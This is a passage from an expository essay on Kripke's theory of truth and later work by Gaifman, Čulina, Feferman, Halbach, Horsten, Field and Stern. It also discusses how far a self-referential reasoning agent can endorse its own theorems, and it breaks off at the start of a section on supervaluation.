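Schindler credits Kripke and John Burgess with proving that the grounded truths are as hard to identify as any Π¹₁ set. For every Π¹₁ set, a program can turn questions about what belongs to it into questions about which sentences are grounded truths. It follows that no algorithm can list the grounded truths, even with an oracle that answers every question of arithmetic, and that no computer-checkable system of axioms and rules can prove exactly these sentences. Schindler therefore objects that the set of grounded truths isn't a theory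 in the true sense of the word.

According to Kripke, the sets of numbers that formulas define in the minimal fixed point are exactly the Π¹₁ sets. Formulas without truth-value gaps define exactly the hyperarithmetical sets, which are the Π¹₁ sets whose complements are also Π¹₁. Schindler gives a new proof of Volker Halbach's result that Tarski's hierarchy defines these same sets if it has a level for every recursive ordinal. So Kripke's language, with a single truth predicate T, can define everything this hierarchy can using only gap-free formulas. Formulas with gaps can define more, including the set of grounded truths.

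Choosing a different fixed point may not make the set of truths simpler. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) proves that, for every fixed point in the Kripkean family it studies, the set of truths is at least as complex as any Π¹₁ set. According to the philosopher Philip Kremer, Burgess's survey "The truth is never simple" covers various sets that could represent truth in arithmetic with a truth predicate. Defining the least complex of these sets requires one quantifier over sets of numbers, and defining the most complex requires two, as in "for every set there is a set such that".

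The intrinsic sentences are harder to identify than the grounded or the paradoxical ones. We can show that a sentence isn't paradoxical by finding one fixed point that gives it a value, but to show that it is intrinsic, we also have to compare that fixed point with all the others. Walsh cites Burgess's exact result that membership in the set of intrinsic sentences takes the form "there is a set of numbers such that", followed by a condition that may itself refer to a Π¹₁ set.

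### What "could" and "cannot" leave out

Kripke explains informally that we could consistently give the truth-teller a truth value, and that the liar cannot have one. He doesn't explain intrinsic sentences in such terms. Walsh asks whether this omission is a coincidence, and answers with a theorem.

Walsh's modal language has formulas T(x) and F(x), for "x is true" and "x is false", and the connectives "not" and "and". It also has an operator □, which means "in every fixed point". From this we can define ◇, "in at least one fixed point", which corresponds to Kripke's "could". Two of Kripke's notions are then easy to define:

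- x is grounded: □T(x) or □F(x).
- x is paradoxical: not ◇T(x), and not ◇F(x).

A formula about one sentence can only sort sentences by which statuses they have in at least one fixed point. There are three statuses (true, false and without a value), which gives eight combinations. Only six are possible, because every sentence has at least one status, and a sentence that is true in some fixed points and false in others has no value in the minimal one.

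| Statuses across all fixed points | Examples |
|---|---|
| Always true | 0 = 0 |
| Always false | 0 = 1 |
| Always without a value | The liar |
| Sometimes true, otherwise without a value | The tautology-teller; "the truth-teller or its negation" |
| Sometimes false, otherwise without a value | The negations of those two sentences |
| Sometimes true, sometimes false, otherwise without a value | The truth-teller |

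Every set of sentences that the language can define is a union of some of these six groups, so there are 2⁶ = 64 definable sets. The set of intrinsic sentences is not one of them. The tautology-teller is intrinsic and "the truth-teller or its negation" is not, but both belong to the same group, so no formula can apply to one and not the other.

Walsh concludes that it is no coincidence that Kripke avoids modal words here. This is right for the language Walsh studies, but the obstacle is that the language has no quantifiers, not that it is modal. Whether a sentence is intrinsic depends on what happens to other sentences, and a formula with a single variable can't mention them. If we add a quantifier over sentences, we can define "x is intrinsic" as follows:

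◇(x is true or false, and for every sentence y, if T(y) then not ◇F(y), and if F(y) then not ◇T(y)).

In other words, x could have a truth value without any sentence having a value that could instead have been the opposite.

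## Can a language with gaps say that the liar sentence is not true?

T does not hold of the liar sentence, L, at any fixed point, so we can conclude that L is not true. The obvious way to write this in Kripke's language is "not T('L')", but that sentence, like L, has no truth value.

The learner of the word "true" has the same problem. Their rule never lets them deny the liar or the truth-teller, so it never lets them deny that either is true. As Kripke points out, they therefore can't say that the truth-teller is not true, even though it never becomes true.

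"'L is not true' is not true" has no truth value either, nor does any sentence made by repeating this step. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman, 1992) calls a sentence like L a black hole, because every attempt to state whether it is true or false produces another sentence without a truth value. In Kripke's language, every sentence without a truth value is a black hole. We can still describe such a sentence's syntax, for example by saying that L begins with "for some".

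### Why a new predicate brings the contradiction back

Suppose we add a predicate U, where U('A') is true if A has no truth value and false if A has one. We could then use U('L') to say that the liar sentence L has no truth value. But the diagonal lemma gives us a sentence M equivalent to "M is false or has no value", which we can write as "T('not M') or U('M')".

- If M is true, then "not M" is not true and M has a value. Neither half of the disjunction is true, so M is not true.
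- If M is false, then "not M" is true. That makes the first half true, so M is true.
- If M has no value, the second half is true, so M is true.

All three cases are impossible. This is a form of the strengthened liar, a name that Gaifman credits to van Fraassen. The ordinary liar shows that some sentences are neither true nor false, and the strengthened liar then uses our description of those sentences to produce another contradiction.

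Choosing a different formula wouldn't help. Suppose that some formula N(x) is true of exactly the sentences that are not true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is true exactly when N('D') is, and therefore exactly when D is not true. This is a contradiction even if D is neither true nor false, because D is then still not true. Hartry Field's operator "determinately" lets us deny that the liar is determinately true, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the liar is not true.

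Not every sentence about gaps is a problem. "This sentence has no truth value" can simply be false.

Kripke's stages couldn't produce U anyway, because U would make the jump non-monotone. T('0 = 0') has no value at stage 0, so U would hold of it at that stage. But T('0 = 0') is true at stage 1, so U would have to stop holding of it.

Wintein (2011), in *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, proves that we can add U safely if no sentence refers to itself through U. The language can still contain liars built from T alone, and "L has no value" is true in it. Wintein first builds Kripke's fixed point for the sentences without U, then repeatedly revises T and U for the other sentences until both predicates settle at stage ω.

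Wintein applies this to a puzzle. A truthful god knows whether an object is black, yellow or red, and explodes if neither "yes" nor "no" would be a truthful answer. We may ask one question: "Is it the case that either your answer to this question is 'no' and the object is black, or the object is yellow?" The god answers "yes" if the object is yellow and "no" if it is red. If it is black, the question amounts to a liar sentence and the god explodes, so we can infer the colour from the explosion. If the language contains U, we can state this inference in it.

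This requires severe restrictions on the language, though. A sentence that contains U can have only one name, its quotation, and the language's other predicates and functions must not distinguish one such sentence from another. This rules out arithmetic with the usual coding, which can distinguish any two sentences by their codes. The language therefore does not meet Kripke's requirement that it be able to describe its basic syntax. Wintein also considers the restriction too severe for the puzzle, since it excludes questions like "Will you explode at this question?"

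### Kripke's ghost

We can say in the metalanguage, where we use ordinary set theory to describe fixed points, that the liar sentence is not true. The metalanguage needs no gaps, because a sentence either has a truth value in a given fixed point or doesn't. Kripke concedes that needing a metalanguage may be a weakness of his theory: "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." He suspects that many who worked on gaps had hoped for a universal language, which could express everything that can be stated, but he doubts that one can exist. Even his definition of the minimal fixed point belongs to set theory, not to the language whose truths it defines.

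Kripke replies that fixed points are plausible models of natural language before its speakers reflect on how the word "true" comes to apply to sentences. Most people never leave this stage in daily life. Notions such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" arise only when philosophers reflect on that process, so we shouldn't expect to find them in the language being modelled. He thinks the sense in which the liar is "not true" also arises only from this reflection, so we shouldn't expect to find it there either.

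This is convincing for "grounded", which is a technical term, but less so for "not true". In Gaifman's example, Jack says that what he is saying at that moment is nonsense, and Jill agrees that it was. Jill seems to be right, and people understand her without having heard of fixed points. Gaifman objects that her remark can't belong to a stage of language that comes after a construction running through all the recursive ordinals. Kripke could answer that Jill needs to reflect only on Jack's remark, not on the whole construction, but his theory would still need to explain how she does this.

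### Closing off the truth predicate

Kripke also describes a way to make "the liar is not true" assertible. Starting from any fixed point, he keeps the extension of T and makes T false of everything else, which he calls closing off T. Every predicate is then totally defined, so the language is classical again.

Since L is not in the extension of T, T('L') is now false and "not T('L')" is true. L is equivalent to "not T('L')", so L is true as well.

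Closing off gives values to sentences that had none and never changes a value that a sentence already had. The new interpretation of T extends the old one, and the strong Kleene rules agree with the classical rules once there are no gaps. So by monotonicity, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. The table shows what happens to some sentences that had no value if we start from the minimal fixed point.

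| Sentence | Before closing off | After closing off | Does T hold of it? | Its instance of the T-schema, after closing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | True | True | Yes | True |
| The liar | – | True | No | False |
| The negation of the liar | – | False | No | True |
| "This sentence is false" | – | False | No | True |
| The truth-teller | – | False | No | True |
| The negation of the truth-teller | – | True | No | False |
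| The liar or its negation | – | True | No | False |

"This sentence is not true" and "this sentence is false" both lacked a truth value in the fixed point. The first is now true because it says that it was not true in the fixed point, which is correct. The second is now false because it says that it was false there, when in fact it had no value.

The part of the T-schema that survives for every sentence A is

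if T('A') or T('not A'), then: T('A') if and only if A.

To prove this, suppose that T('A') is true. Then A was true in the fixed point and still is, so both sides of the biconditional are true. Suppose instead that T('not A') is true. Then A was false in the fixed point and still is, and T doesn't hold of A, so both sides are false. One half of the full schema, "if T('A') then A", holds unconditionally, because T holds only of sentences that were true in the fixed point, but the other half, "if A then T('A')", fails for the liar.

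T therefore no longer expresses truth for the language it belongs to. L is now true, but T doesn't hold of it, because T still holds of exactly the truths of the fixed point and the closed-off language has more truths. No other extension for T would fix this, because Tarski's theorem applies to every classical language that contains arithmetic. Kripke accepts that only a predicate of the metalanguage expresses the genuine concept of truth for the closed-off language. The Kripke–Feferman axioms describe closed-off languages.

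We could treat the closed-off T as an ordinary predicate, add a new truth predicate T′ and run Kripke's stages again. T′ would hold of L from stage 1, since L doesn't contain T′ and so has a value at stage 0. But a new liar sentence, built with T′, would have no value until we closed off T′ too. Repeating this gives a series of truth predicates much like Tarski's, although each covers far more than one of Tarski's levels.

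### Čulina's case for the largest intrinsic fixed point

Kripke allows us to close off any fixed point. Čulina's *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth* argues for closing off the largest intrinsic fixed point, which involves no arbitrary choices.

The argument starts from how people evaluate a sentence. They work out which other sentences its truth depends on, then what those depend on, and look for values that obey the ordinary rules for truth. The liar has no such value, the truth-teller has two, and the tautology-teller has exactly one, true, which Čulina accepts. "The truth-teller or its negation" gets no value because its parts don't have unique values. The largest intrinsic fixed point gives the same results, and Čulina offers it as the exact version of this procedure.

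Čulina's objection to the minimal fixed point is that Kripke's learner would never discover that the liar lacks a value. At each stage, the learner would find only that the liar has no value yet. Someone who traces what the liar depends on notices the loop and can stop. This describes well how we recognise a liar, but it doesn't favour the larger fixed point. Meadows's test also works backwards from a given sentence and runs into the liar's loop, yet it finds the truths of the minimal fixed point.

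An example by the philosopher Anil Gupta gives Čulina better support. Speaker A makes three false statements about other matters and adds two more, "Everything B says is true" and "Something B says is not true". Speaker B makes three true statements about other matters and adds, "At most one thing A says is true". A's last two statements contradict each other, so at most one of them is true. B's last statement is therefore true, so "Everything B says is true" is true and "Something B says is not true" is false. The minimal fixed point gives none of these three statements a value, because the values of A's last two depend on the value of B's last, which in turn depends on theirs. The largest intrinsic fixed point gives all three the values derived above.

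In a variant, Gupta replaces A's last two statements with a truth-teller and the statement that the truth-teller's negation is true. B's last statement still seems true, but it now has no value even in the largest intrinsic fixed point. Čulina replies that the statement becomes true after closing off, when T holds of nothing that A says.

Čulina sees closing off as how people finish thinking about a paradox. The language keeps its meaning but has two valuations, a primary one given by the fixed point and a final one given by closing off. L has no value in the primary valuation, and it is true in the final one because it correctly states that it is not true in the primary one. The same goes for M if we define "has no value" in terms of T. The contradiction returns only if we confuse the two valuations.

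Čulina also rejects Kripke's complaint about the metalanguage. The final valuation describes the primary one as a mechanic's language describes engines, and nobody expects the mechanic's language to contain its own truth predicate. This explains why the paradoxes don't come back. But when we call L true in the final valuation, we use a notion of truth that T doesn't express. Čulina agrees that this takes a further metalanguage, but regards it as a different problem from the paradoxes. The approach therefore still doesn't provide a universal language.

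### Gaifman's tokens

Gaifman simplifies Jack and Jill's exchange to two lines of text. Both contain the same sentence, "The sentence on line 1 is not true", so line 1 is about itself and line 2 is about line 1.

We conclude that the sentence on line 1 is not true because evaluating it is circular. Line 2 states this conclusion, so it seems to be true, but it uses the same words as line 1. In a fixed point neither line has a value, and after closing off, both are true. Čulina separates them by reading line 1 in the primary valuation and line 2 in the final one, although nothing in their wording requires this.

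Gaifman separates them by giving truth values to tokens, which are particular occurrences of a sentence. He uses three values: true, false and GAP. GAP records that a token has failed, not merely that it hasn't received a value, and later steps can use that failure. The procedure has three main kinds of rule.

- The ordinary rules are like Kripke's. For example, a token of "p is true" gets the same value as p if p is true or false.
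- The closed-loop rule applies to a group of tokens that all depend on one another and on no other unevaluated tokens. If no rule can make any of them true or false, they all get GAP at once.
- The jump rule applies when p has GAP. Any token of "p is true" or "p is false" that doesn't itself have GAP becomes false.

Applied to the two lines, the procedure works as follows.

1. Line 1 is the negation of "the sentence on line 1 is true". To evaluate line 1 we need the value of the part after the negation, and to evaluate that part we need the value of line 1.
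2. These two tokens form a closed loop, and no ordinary rule gives either of them a value. Both get GAP.
3. Line 2 contains its own token of "the sentence on line 1 is true". This token depends on line 1, but line 1 doesn't depend on it, so it wasn't in the loop. Because line 1 has GAP, the jump rule makes this token false.
4. Line 2 is the negation of a false token, so it is true.

The method also handles longer conversations. Suppose Jack says that either a certain conjecture is true or Jill's statement is false, while Jill says that Jack's statement is true. Joan says that Jill's statement is not true, and John says that neither Jill's statement nor Joan's is true. If the conjecture is false, Jack's and Jill's statements form a closed loop and both get GAP. Joan's statement is therefore true, which makes John's false. In Kripke's construction, all four statements would lack a value.

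Gaifman proves that the result doesn't depend on the order in which we apply the rules. Two tokens of the same sentence can differ in value only if one of them has GAP, so no sentence is true in one place and false in another. If each token depends on only finitely many others, then under mild conditions we can truly state of any failed token that it is neither true nor false. (Since nobody may have written the required sentence down, Gaifman's official theory replaces tokens with "pointers", which can be any objects that we use to pick out sentences.)

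This covers the conversations that philosophers usually discuss, but not arithmetic with a truth predicate, where a general claim can depend on infinitely many sentences. Black holes return in languages rich enough to describe their own pointers. More refined rules remove some of them, but Gaifman thinks it very plausible that rich languages must always have black holes. He has no proof, because the usual argument from the liar no longer works.

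His approach also makes reasoning more awkward. Normally, we can repeat an established sentence anywhere in a proof. Here, we can't infer line 1 from line 2, even though they contain the same words and every word refers to the same thing. We have to keep track of where each copy appears and what it depends on.

### Is closing off enough for a self-referential reasoner?

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász make a related objection in the 2013 draft that MIRI published. They say that languages with gaps have no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. They add that the undefined sentences include many about properties that matter to a reasoner interested in self-reference, not just pathological examples.

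A fixed point can't contain a test for its own gaps, as the strengthened liar shows. The closed-off language contains a test for gaps in the original fixed point: "x is a sentence, and T holds of neither x nor its negation". All sentences of the closed-off language have truth values, so it has no gaps of its own to test for.

They are also right that there are infinitely many gaps. "L and 0 = 0", "L and 1 = 1" and so on all lack a truth value. Closing off fills these gaps, but it also makes infinitely many instances of the T-schema false. If A had no truth value before closing off, then T holds of neither A nor "not A", although exactly one of them is now true. So exactly one of their two instances of the T-schema is false.

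Whether closing off the language is enough depends on what the reasoner wants to claim. Suppose the dam agent reasons classically and all its theorems are true in the closed-off language. It wants to assert the Global Reflection Principle for its own theory, which says that everything it proves is true. One of its theorems is "L or not L". T is undefined for this theorem in the fixed point, so the principle has no truth value there. After closing off, T is false of the theorem, so the principle is false and the agent still cannot truthfully use it to endorse its own reasoning.

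The weaker claim that T never holds of the negation of a theorem is true after closing off. If T held of "not A", then "not A" would be true, so A couldn't be a theorem. If a sentence that doesn't contain T, such as "opening gate 7 is safe", is a theorem, then T holds of it, because such a sentence always has a value in the fixed point and T doesn't hold of its negation.

The agent can make claims about gates without closing off T, because "Every theorem that doesn't contain T is true" already has a truth value in the minimal fixed point. The 2013 complaint is therefore much more serious for an agent trying to endorse its reasoning about truth than for one trying to endorse only its reasoning about dams. The agent still can't prove either of these weaker claims. Given the simplest facts about T, each implies that the agent's theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the agent can't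 prove that.

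## How well can one reason with a truth predicate that has gaps?

As long as the dam agent reasons classically, it can't truthfully say that everything it proves is true. It could instead give up classical logic and assert only what is true in Kripke's fixed points. Under the strong Kleene scheme, it would then lose some of the most basic laws of logic.

### The laws that go missing

"Every true sentence is true" has no truth value in any fixed point. Written out, it is

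For every x, if T(x) then T(x).

The claim that every true sentence is true has an instance for the liar, "if T('L') then T('L')". Since "if A then B" abbreviates "not A, or B", this instance is "not T('L'), or T('L')". Neither half has a truth value, so the disjunction has none. The instances for grounded sentences are true and no instance is false, so the general claim has no value either. Likewise, "if A then A" has no value whenever A has none. Supervaluation restores these laws, but it also makes some disjunctions true when neither half is true.

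One ungrounded belief does similar damage to what an agent can say about its beliefs. Suppose it has a thousand, of which 999 are grounded truths about the dam and the last is the truth-teller. In the minimal fixed point:

- "All my beliefs are true" has no value, because its instance for the truth-teller has none.
- "Every true belief of mine is about the dam" has no value. The truth-teller isn't about the dam, and T is undefined for it.
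- "All my beliefs about the dam are true" is true, because the truth-teller isn't one of them.
- "At least 999 of my beliefs are true" is true.

If one of the beliefs about the dam were false, "All my beliefs are true" would be false even though the truth-teller is ungrounded. So an ungrounded belief can prevent a general claim from being true, but the claim is still false if it has a counterexample.

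When some sentences are neither true nor false, we can still infer B from A and "if A then B", but conditional proof, where we suppose A, derive B, and conclude "if A then B", fails. For example, if we suppose the liar sentence L, we can trivially derive L, but "if L then L" is neither true nor false. Mathematicians use conditional proof constantly, and Feferman complained in 1984 that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in logics of this kind. Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez (2020), in *Nonclassical truth with classical strength*, suggest testing this complaint by measuring how much mathematics a theory of truth can prove.

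### KF: classical reasoning about a predicate with gaps

Feferman's own theory, KF, keeps classical logic and describes the gappy predicate from outside. It consists of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas that contain T, and axioms about truth. In the version given by Halbach and Horsten (2006), in *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, the main ones are as follows, for all sentences A and B:

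- T holds of an equation if and only if its two sides have the same value, and of a negated equation if and only if they differ.
- T('not not A') if and only if T('A').
- T('A and B') if and only if T('A') and T('B').
- T('not (A and B)') if and only if T('not A') or T('not B').
- T('T('A')') if and only if T('A').
- T('not T('A')') if and only if T('not A').
- T('A') and T('not A') are never both the case.

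"Or" and the quantifiers have pairs of axioms like those for "and". These axioms express the strong Kleene rules and the fixed-point condition, and they hold in every closed-off consistent fixed point. KF has no axiom equating T('not A') with "not T('A')", because adding one would make it inconsistent.

KF proves the liar. Halbach and Horsten use a language with enough names for L to be literally the sentence "not T('L')", and the proof is short:

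1. Suppose T('L'). Since L is "not T('L')", this means T('not T('L')').
2. By the axiom for denials of truth, T('not L').
3. But T('L') and T('not L') are never both the case. So our supposition was wrong, and not T('L').
4. This last sentence is L, so we have proved L.

KF therefore proves both L and that L is not true. Both theorems hold in a closed-off fixed point, where T applies to exactly the sentences that were true before closing off. But a reasoner who adopts KF has to assert L while denying that L is true.

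Dropping the last axiom blocks this proof, since L might then be both true and false, but it doesn't make KF's theorems match the sentences KF calls true. Halbach and Horsten show that even without that axiom, KF becomes inconsistent if we add rules for passing from any theorem A to T('A') and back. "L or T('L')" and "not L or not T('L')" are both classical theorems. Applying the first rule to "L or T('L')" gives "T('L') or T('T('L')')", which reduces to T('L'). The other theorem gives T('not L') in the same way. Together they yield T('L and not L'), and passing back to "L and not L" gives a contradiction.

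The logician William Reinhardt proposed treating KF as an instrument. We would assert A only when KF proves T('A'), and all such sentences are true in every fixed point. He asked whether each of these sentences has a proof in KF whose every line KF also proves true, and Halbach and Horsten showed that some don't. Most of KF's axioms have no value in the fixed points, because they have instances about the liar. Without these axioms, KF proves only arithmetical sentences that Peano arithmetic already proves. KF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and proves that this is true, but only with proofs that use sentences Reinhardt would not assert.

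### PKF: reasoning inside the gaps

Halbach and Horsten's alternative is PKF, short for "partial Kripke–Feferman". It uses a strong Kleene logic and turns KF's axioms into rules of inference. An inference from one sentence to another is sound if it never leads from a truth to something untrue, and if the premise is false whenever the conclusion is. The main rules allow us to infer, in both directions:

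- between T('A and B') and "T('A') and T('B')", with similar rules for "or" and the quantifiers
- between T('T('A')') and T('A')
- between T('not A') and "not T('A')".

There is also a rule of induction. If A(n + 1) follows from A(n), then A(0) is enough to infer A of any number.

The third pair of rules is harmless here because PKF doesn't prove "L or not L". PKF proves A exactly when it proves T('A'), and everything it proves is true in every fixed point, so it proves neither the liar nor its negation. For some sentences A, it doesn't even prove "if A then A". But it does prove "A or not A" for every arithmetical sentence A, which is enough to restore all the classical rules for A, so arithmetical reasoning that doesn't use the truth predicate remains classical.

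PKF also does better than KF on the Global Reflection Principle, the claim that everything a theory proves is true. KF refutes this claim about itself, because it proves L and proves that L isn't true. The corresponding claim about PKF is true in every fixed point. PKF can't prove it, by Gödel's second theorem, but an agent that reasons in PKF and trusts its theorems isn't relying on a claim it can refute.

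### How much arithmetic each theory proves

PKF's drawback is that it proves fewer arithmetical sentences than KF. Both theories prove some that Peano arithmetic can't, and we can compare their strength by finding how many levels of Tarski's hierarchy are needed to prove the same arithmetical sentences as each.

| Theory | Levels of the hierarchy that match it in arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Friedman and Sheard's classical theory | All finite levels |
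| PKF | All levels below ω^ω |
| KF | All levels below ε₀ |
| KF with Feferman's stronger schematic rule | All levels below Γ₀ |

The ordinal ω² is the length of infinitely many copies of the natural numbers laid end to end, ω³ is the length of infinitely many copies of ω², and ω^ω is the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and Γ₀ is much larger. All these ordinals are recursive, so they lie below the stage where Kripke's construction reaches its first fixed point. Another common measure of a theory's strength is the length of the orderings it can prove to have no endless descent. Fischer and colleagues report that this length is φ_ω(0) for PKF and φ_ε₀(0) for KF, where φ is a family of functions that grows much faster than repeated exponentiation.

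PKF reaches ω^ω by showing, level by level, that T has no gaps on the sentences of Tarski's hierarchy. If the sentences on all lower levels have truth values, so do those on the next. Repeating this step takes PKF from any level b to b + ω, then to b + ω², and so on. Each power of ω needs its own, longer proof. A classical reasoner can cover all the powers at once by induction on k, using the formula "for every b, if there are no gaps below b, then there are none below b + ω^k". For each k, PKF can prove only the inference from "there are no gaps below b" to "there are none below b + ω^k". Without conditional proof, it can't turn that inference into a formula to use in the induction.

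Checking the safety of a dam doesn't require the extra theorems that KF proves and PKF can't. A typical one is that PKF is consistent. These theorems matter to someone who starts from Peano arithmetic and wants to work out everything that trusting it involves. Each new level of the hierarchy lets that person endorse the theory on the level below, and KF can replace many more levels than PKF can.

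### Is this the price of giving up classical logic?

Halbach and Nicolai, in *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, argue that restricting classical logic for the word "true" damages mathematical reasoning itself. They compare versions of KF and PKF that allow a sentence to be both true and false. When induction is restricted to formulas without T, PKF proves exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true. The difference appears only when both theories extend induction to formulas with T, so PKF's principles of truth are not at fault.

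One could object that induction for formulas about truth is a principle about truth. Halbach and Nicolai reply that mathematicians use induction with whatever vocabulary they have and don't ask for a new justification each time. This is persuasive, but PKF does have induction for formulas with T. It lacks a way to state certain inferences as conditionals. Halbach and Nicolai concede that their argument won't persuade anyone who thinks classical logic is wrong about truth. It is aimed at people who otherwise accept classical logic and consider this restriction a minor drawback.

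Halbach had defended PKF in his earlier paper with Horsten, on the grounds that nobody needs to do mathematics in partial logic. They expected any natural theory of Kripke's fixed points in strong Kleene logic to be as weak as PKF, but admitted they couldn't prove this because "natural" has no mathematical definition. Fischer and colleagues report that Nicolai later recovered the sentences KF proves true by adding stronger forms of induction along the ordinals to PKF. But a classical reasoner can prove these forms of induction, which Nicolai adds as axioms.

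Field's *The Power of Naive Truth* instead adds a predicate "strongly classical", which always obeys classical logic. A sentence is strongly true if it is both true and strongly classical. Strong truth behaves as truth does in KF, so Field can translate KF's proofs into his theory and prove the same arithmetical theorems. A schematic version of the theory reaches the ordinal Γ₀, and ordinary truth remains transparent in both versions.

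Field's theory rejects both the ordinary liar and the claim that the liar is untrue, but it accepts "this sentence is not strongly true". If that sentence were strongly true, it would be true, and so not strongly true. It is therefore not strongly true, which is what it states, so it is true but not strongly classical. KF's strange verdict that the liar holds but isn't true becomes the unsurprising one that a sentence can be true without being strongly true.

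Field doesn't claim that "strongly classical" is a clear everyday notion, but one can read it as "grounded" for sentences that don't contain the new predicate. He grants that Feferman's complaint still applies to sentences that aren't strongly classical. He decides against dismissing the whole contest because he thinks it is worthwhile to work out what a theory commits us to. He had considered dismissing it because someone who already accepts standard set theory can prove all the arithmetic in question without a theory of truth.

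### Field's conditional

Field has worked on a new conditional, A → B, for reasoning outside the strongly classical sentences. Kripke's result covers only languages of very limited expressive power, as Field notes in *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth*, and conditionals are a large part of what those languages lack. The version in *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003) makes every sentence of the form A → A true and restores the whole T-schema.

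To describe the construction, let 1 stand for truth, 0 for falsity and ½ for a gap.

1. At stage 0, every sentence of the form A → B has ½. We hold these values fixed and build Kripke's minimal fixed point on top of them, which settles the status of all other sentences.
2. At the next stage, A → B has 1 if A's value at the previous stage was no higher than B's, and 0 if it was higher. We then build a new fixed point from scratch, and continue in the same way.
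3. At a limit stage, A → B has 1 if, from some earlier stage on, A's value was never higher than B's. It has 0 if, from some earlier stage on, A's value was always higher. Otherwise it has ½.

A value assigned at one of these stages can be withdrawn at a later one, unlike in Kripke's construction. A sentence counts as true if its value is always 1 from some stage on, false if its value is always 0 from some stage on, and a gap otherwise.

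The T-schema follows quickly. Every stage contains a fixed point, so T('A') and A have the same value there. Since neither is higher, T('A') → A and A → T('A') both have value 1 from stage 1 onwards. This includes the liar, where both sides have value ½. "Every true sentence is true" is also true if we write it with the new arrow. "All my beliefs are true" is false when said by the agent that believes the truth-teller, because "I believe the truth-teller" has value 1 and "the truth-teller is true" has only ½.

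The hard case is a sentence K equivalent to "T('K') → 0 = 1", known as a Curry sentence after the logician Haskell Curry. K has value ½ at stage 0. That is higher than the value of "0 = 1", which is 0, so K has 0 at stage 1. The two values are now equal, so K has 1 at stage 2. K keeps alternating between 0 and 1 until stage ω, where it returns to ½ and the cycle starts again. Its value never settles, so K is a gap.

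Field avoids Curry's paradox by giving up conditional proof. Let K be the sentence T('K') → 0 = 1, and suppose T('K'). By transparency we have K, so 0 = 1 follows. Conditional proof would now give T('K') → 0 = 1 without the supposition. But this is K, so T('K') would hold, and 0 = 1 would follow.

An agent that uses this conditional also can't truthfully say that its own rule of inference, which lets it infer B from A and A → B, preserves truth. To say so is to claim that if A and A → B are both true, then so is B. If A is K and B is "0 = 1", this claim has the same value as K at every stage after the first, so it is a gap. The agent can use the rule, but it can't give the usual argument from true axioms and truth-preserving rules that everything it proves is true.

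### Describing the liar with "determinately"

Field defines "determinately A", or Det(A), as "A and not (A → not A)". The liar L and its negation both have value ½, so L → not L has value 1 from stage 1 onwards, and Det(L) has value 0. "The liar is not determinately true" and "the liar is not determinately false" are therefore both true sentences of the language.

A new liar appears as soon as we have this operator. Let L₁ be equivalent to "L₁ is not determinately true".

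| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ → not L₁ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| L₁ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Det(L₁) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Det(Det(L₁)) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L₁ never settles, and neither does Det(L₁), so we can't truthfully say that L₁ is not determinately true. We can say that it is not determinately determinately true, because the last row stays at 0. But a further liar, L₂, says of itself that it is not determinately determinately true, and we need "determinately" three times to describe L₂.

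Welch, in *On Field's "Saving Truth from Paradox"*, describes this as a hierarchy of determinateness. Since the language can talk about the truth of sentences with any number of "determinately"s, the hierarchy continues past the finite levels. No level is enough to describe every defective sentence, because no formula of the language can hold of exactly the sentences that are not true. This resembles Tarski's hierarchy but is less troublesome, because Dean and Nixon can use "true" and "false" without choosing levels. Only someone explaining what is wrong with a paradox needs to count the "determinately"s.

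### Stern's conditional

Stern's *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* makes the opposite choice. For Stern, a conditional is adequate only if it obeys the deduction theorem, which says that B follows from A together with some premises exactly when A → B follows from those premises alone. This gives both conditional proof and the rule for inferring B from A and A → B. The argument about K shows that such a conditional can't coexist with unrestricted inference between A and T('A') unless we give up a basic rule about premises, such as the freedom to use one twice. Stern keeps those rules and restricts the rules for truth.

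Under this approach, the value of A → B depends on more than the current values of A and B. We choose a collection of interpretations, which may have gaps, and specify which of them are admissible extensions of each one. A → B is true under an interpretation if B is true under every admissible extension that makes A true, where each interpretation counts as an extension of itself. So A → A is always true, even if A is the liar sentence.

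Stern constructs collections that contain interpretations where A and T('A') have the same truth value for every sentence A. K shows why they must also contain interpretations where this fails. Let I be an interpretation where it holds. If K were true under I, T('K') would be too, and so would "0 = 1". So K isn't true under I, which means that some admissible extension makes T('K') true. K isn't true under that extension, since "0 = 1" would again follow, so T('K') is true there although K isn't.

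So T('K') → K isn't true under I, even though transparency holds there, meaning that T('K') and K have the same status. We can't always replace K with T('K') inside a conditional. Stern reserves the word "transparency" for the stronger property that allows this replacement, which Field's theory has. Field's reasoner can assert every instance of the T-schema but can't use conditional proof, and the reverse is true of Stern's.

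Stern's side of this trade-off looks better for proving things. Fischer and colleagues add a similar conditional to a theory like PKF, and keep A and T('A') interchangeable for sentences without the conditional. The new theory proves the same arithmetical sentences as KF, and its schematic version matches KF's up to Γ₀, because the conditional restores the classical argument for induction along the ordinals. The logic is still not classical, and "L or not L" is still not a theorem. PKF was therefore weak because it lacked a conditional that supports conditional proof, and a reasoner can have one without giving up the gaps.

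## How far does supervaluation narrow the gaps?

The sentence "the liar is true or it is not" has no truth value in any strong Kleene fixed point, because neither half has one. But one half would be true whichever value we gave the liar. Under supervaluation, a sentence is true if it would be true however we filled T's gaps, so this one is true. Bas van Fraassen developed the method in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and Kripke showed that his own construction also works with it.

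### Every way of filling the gaps

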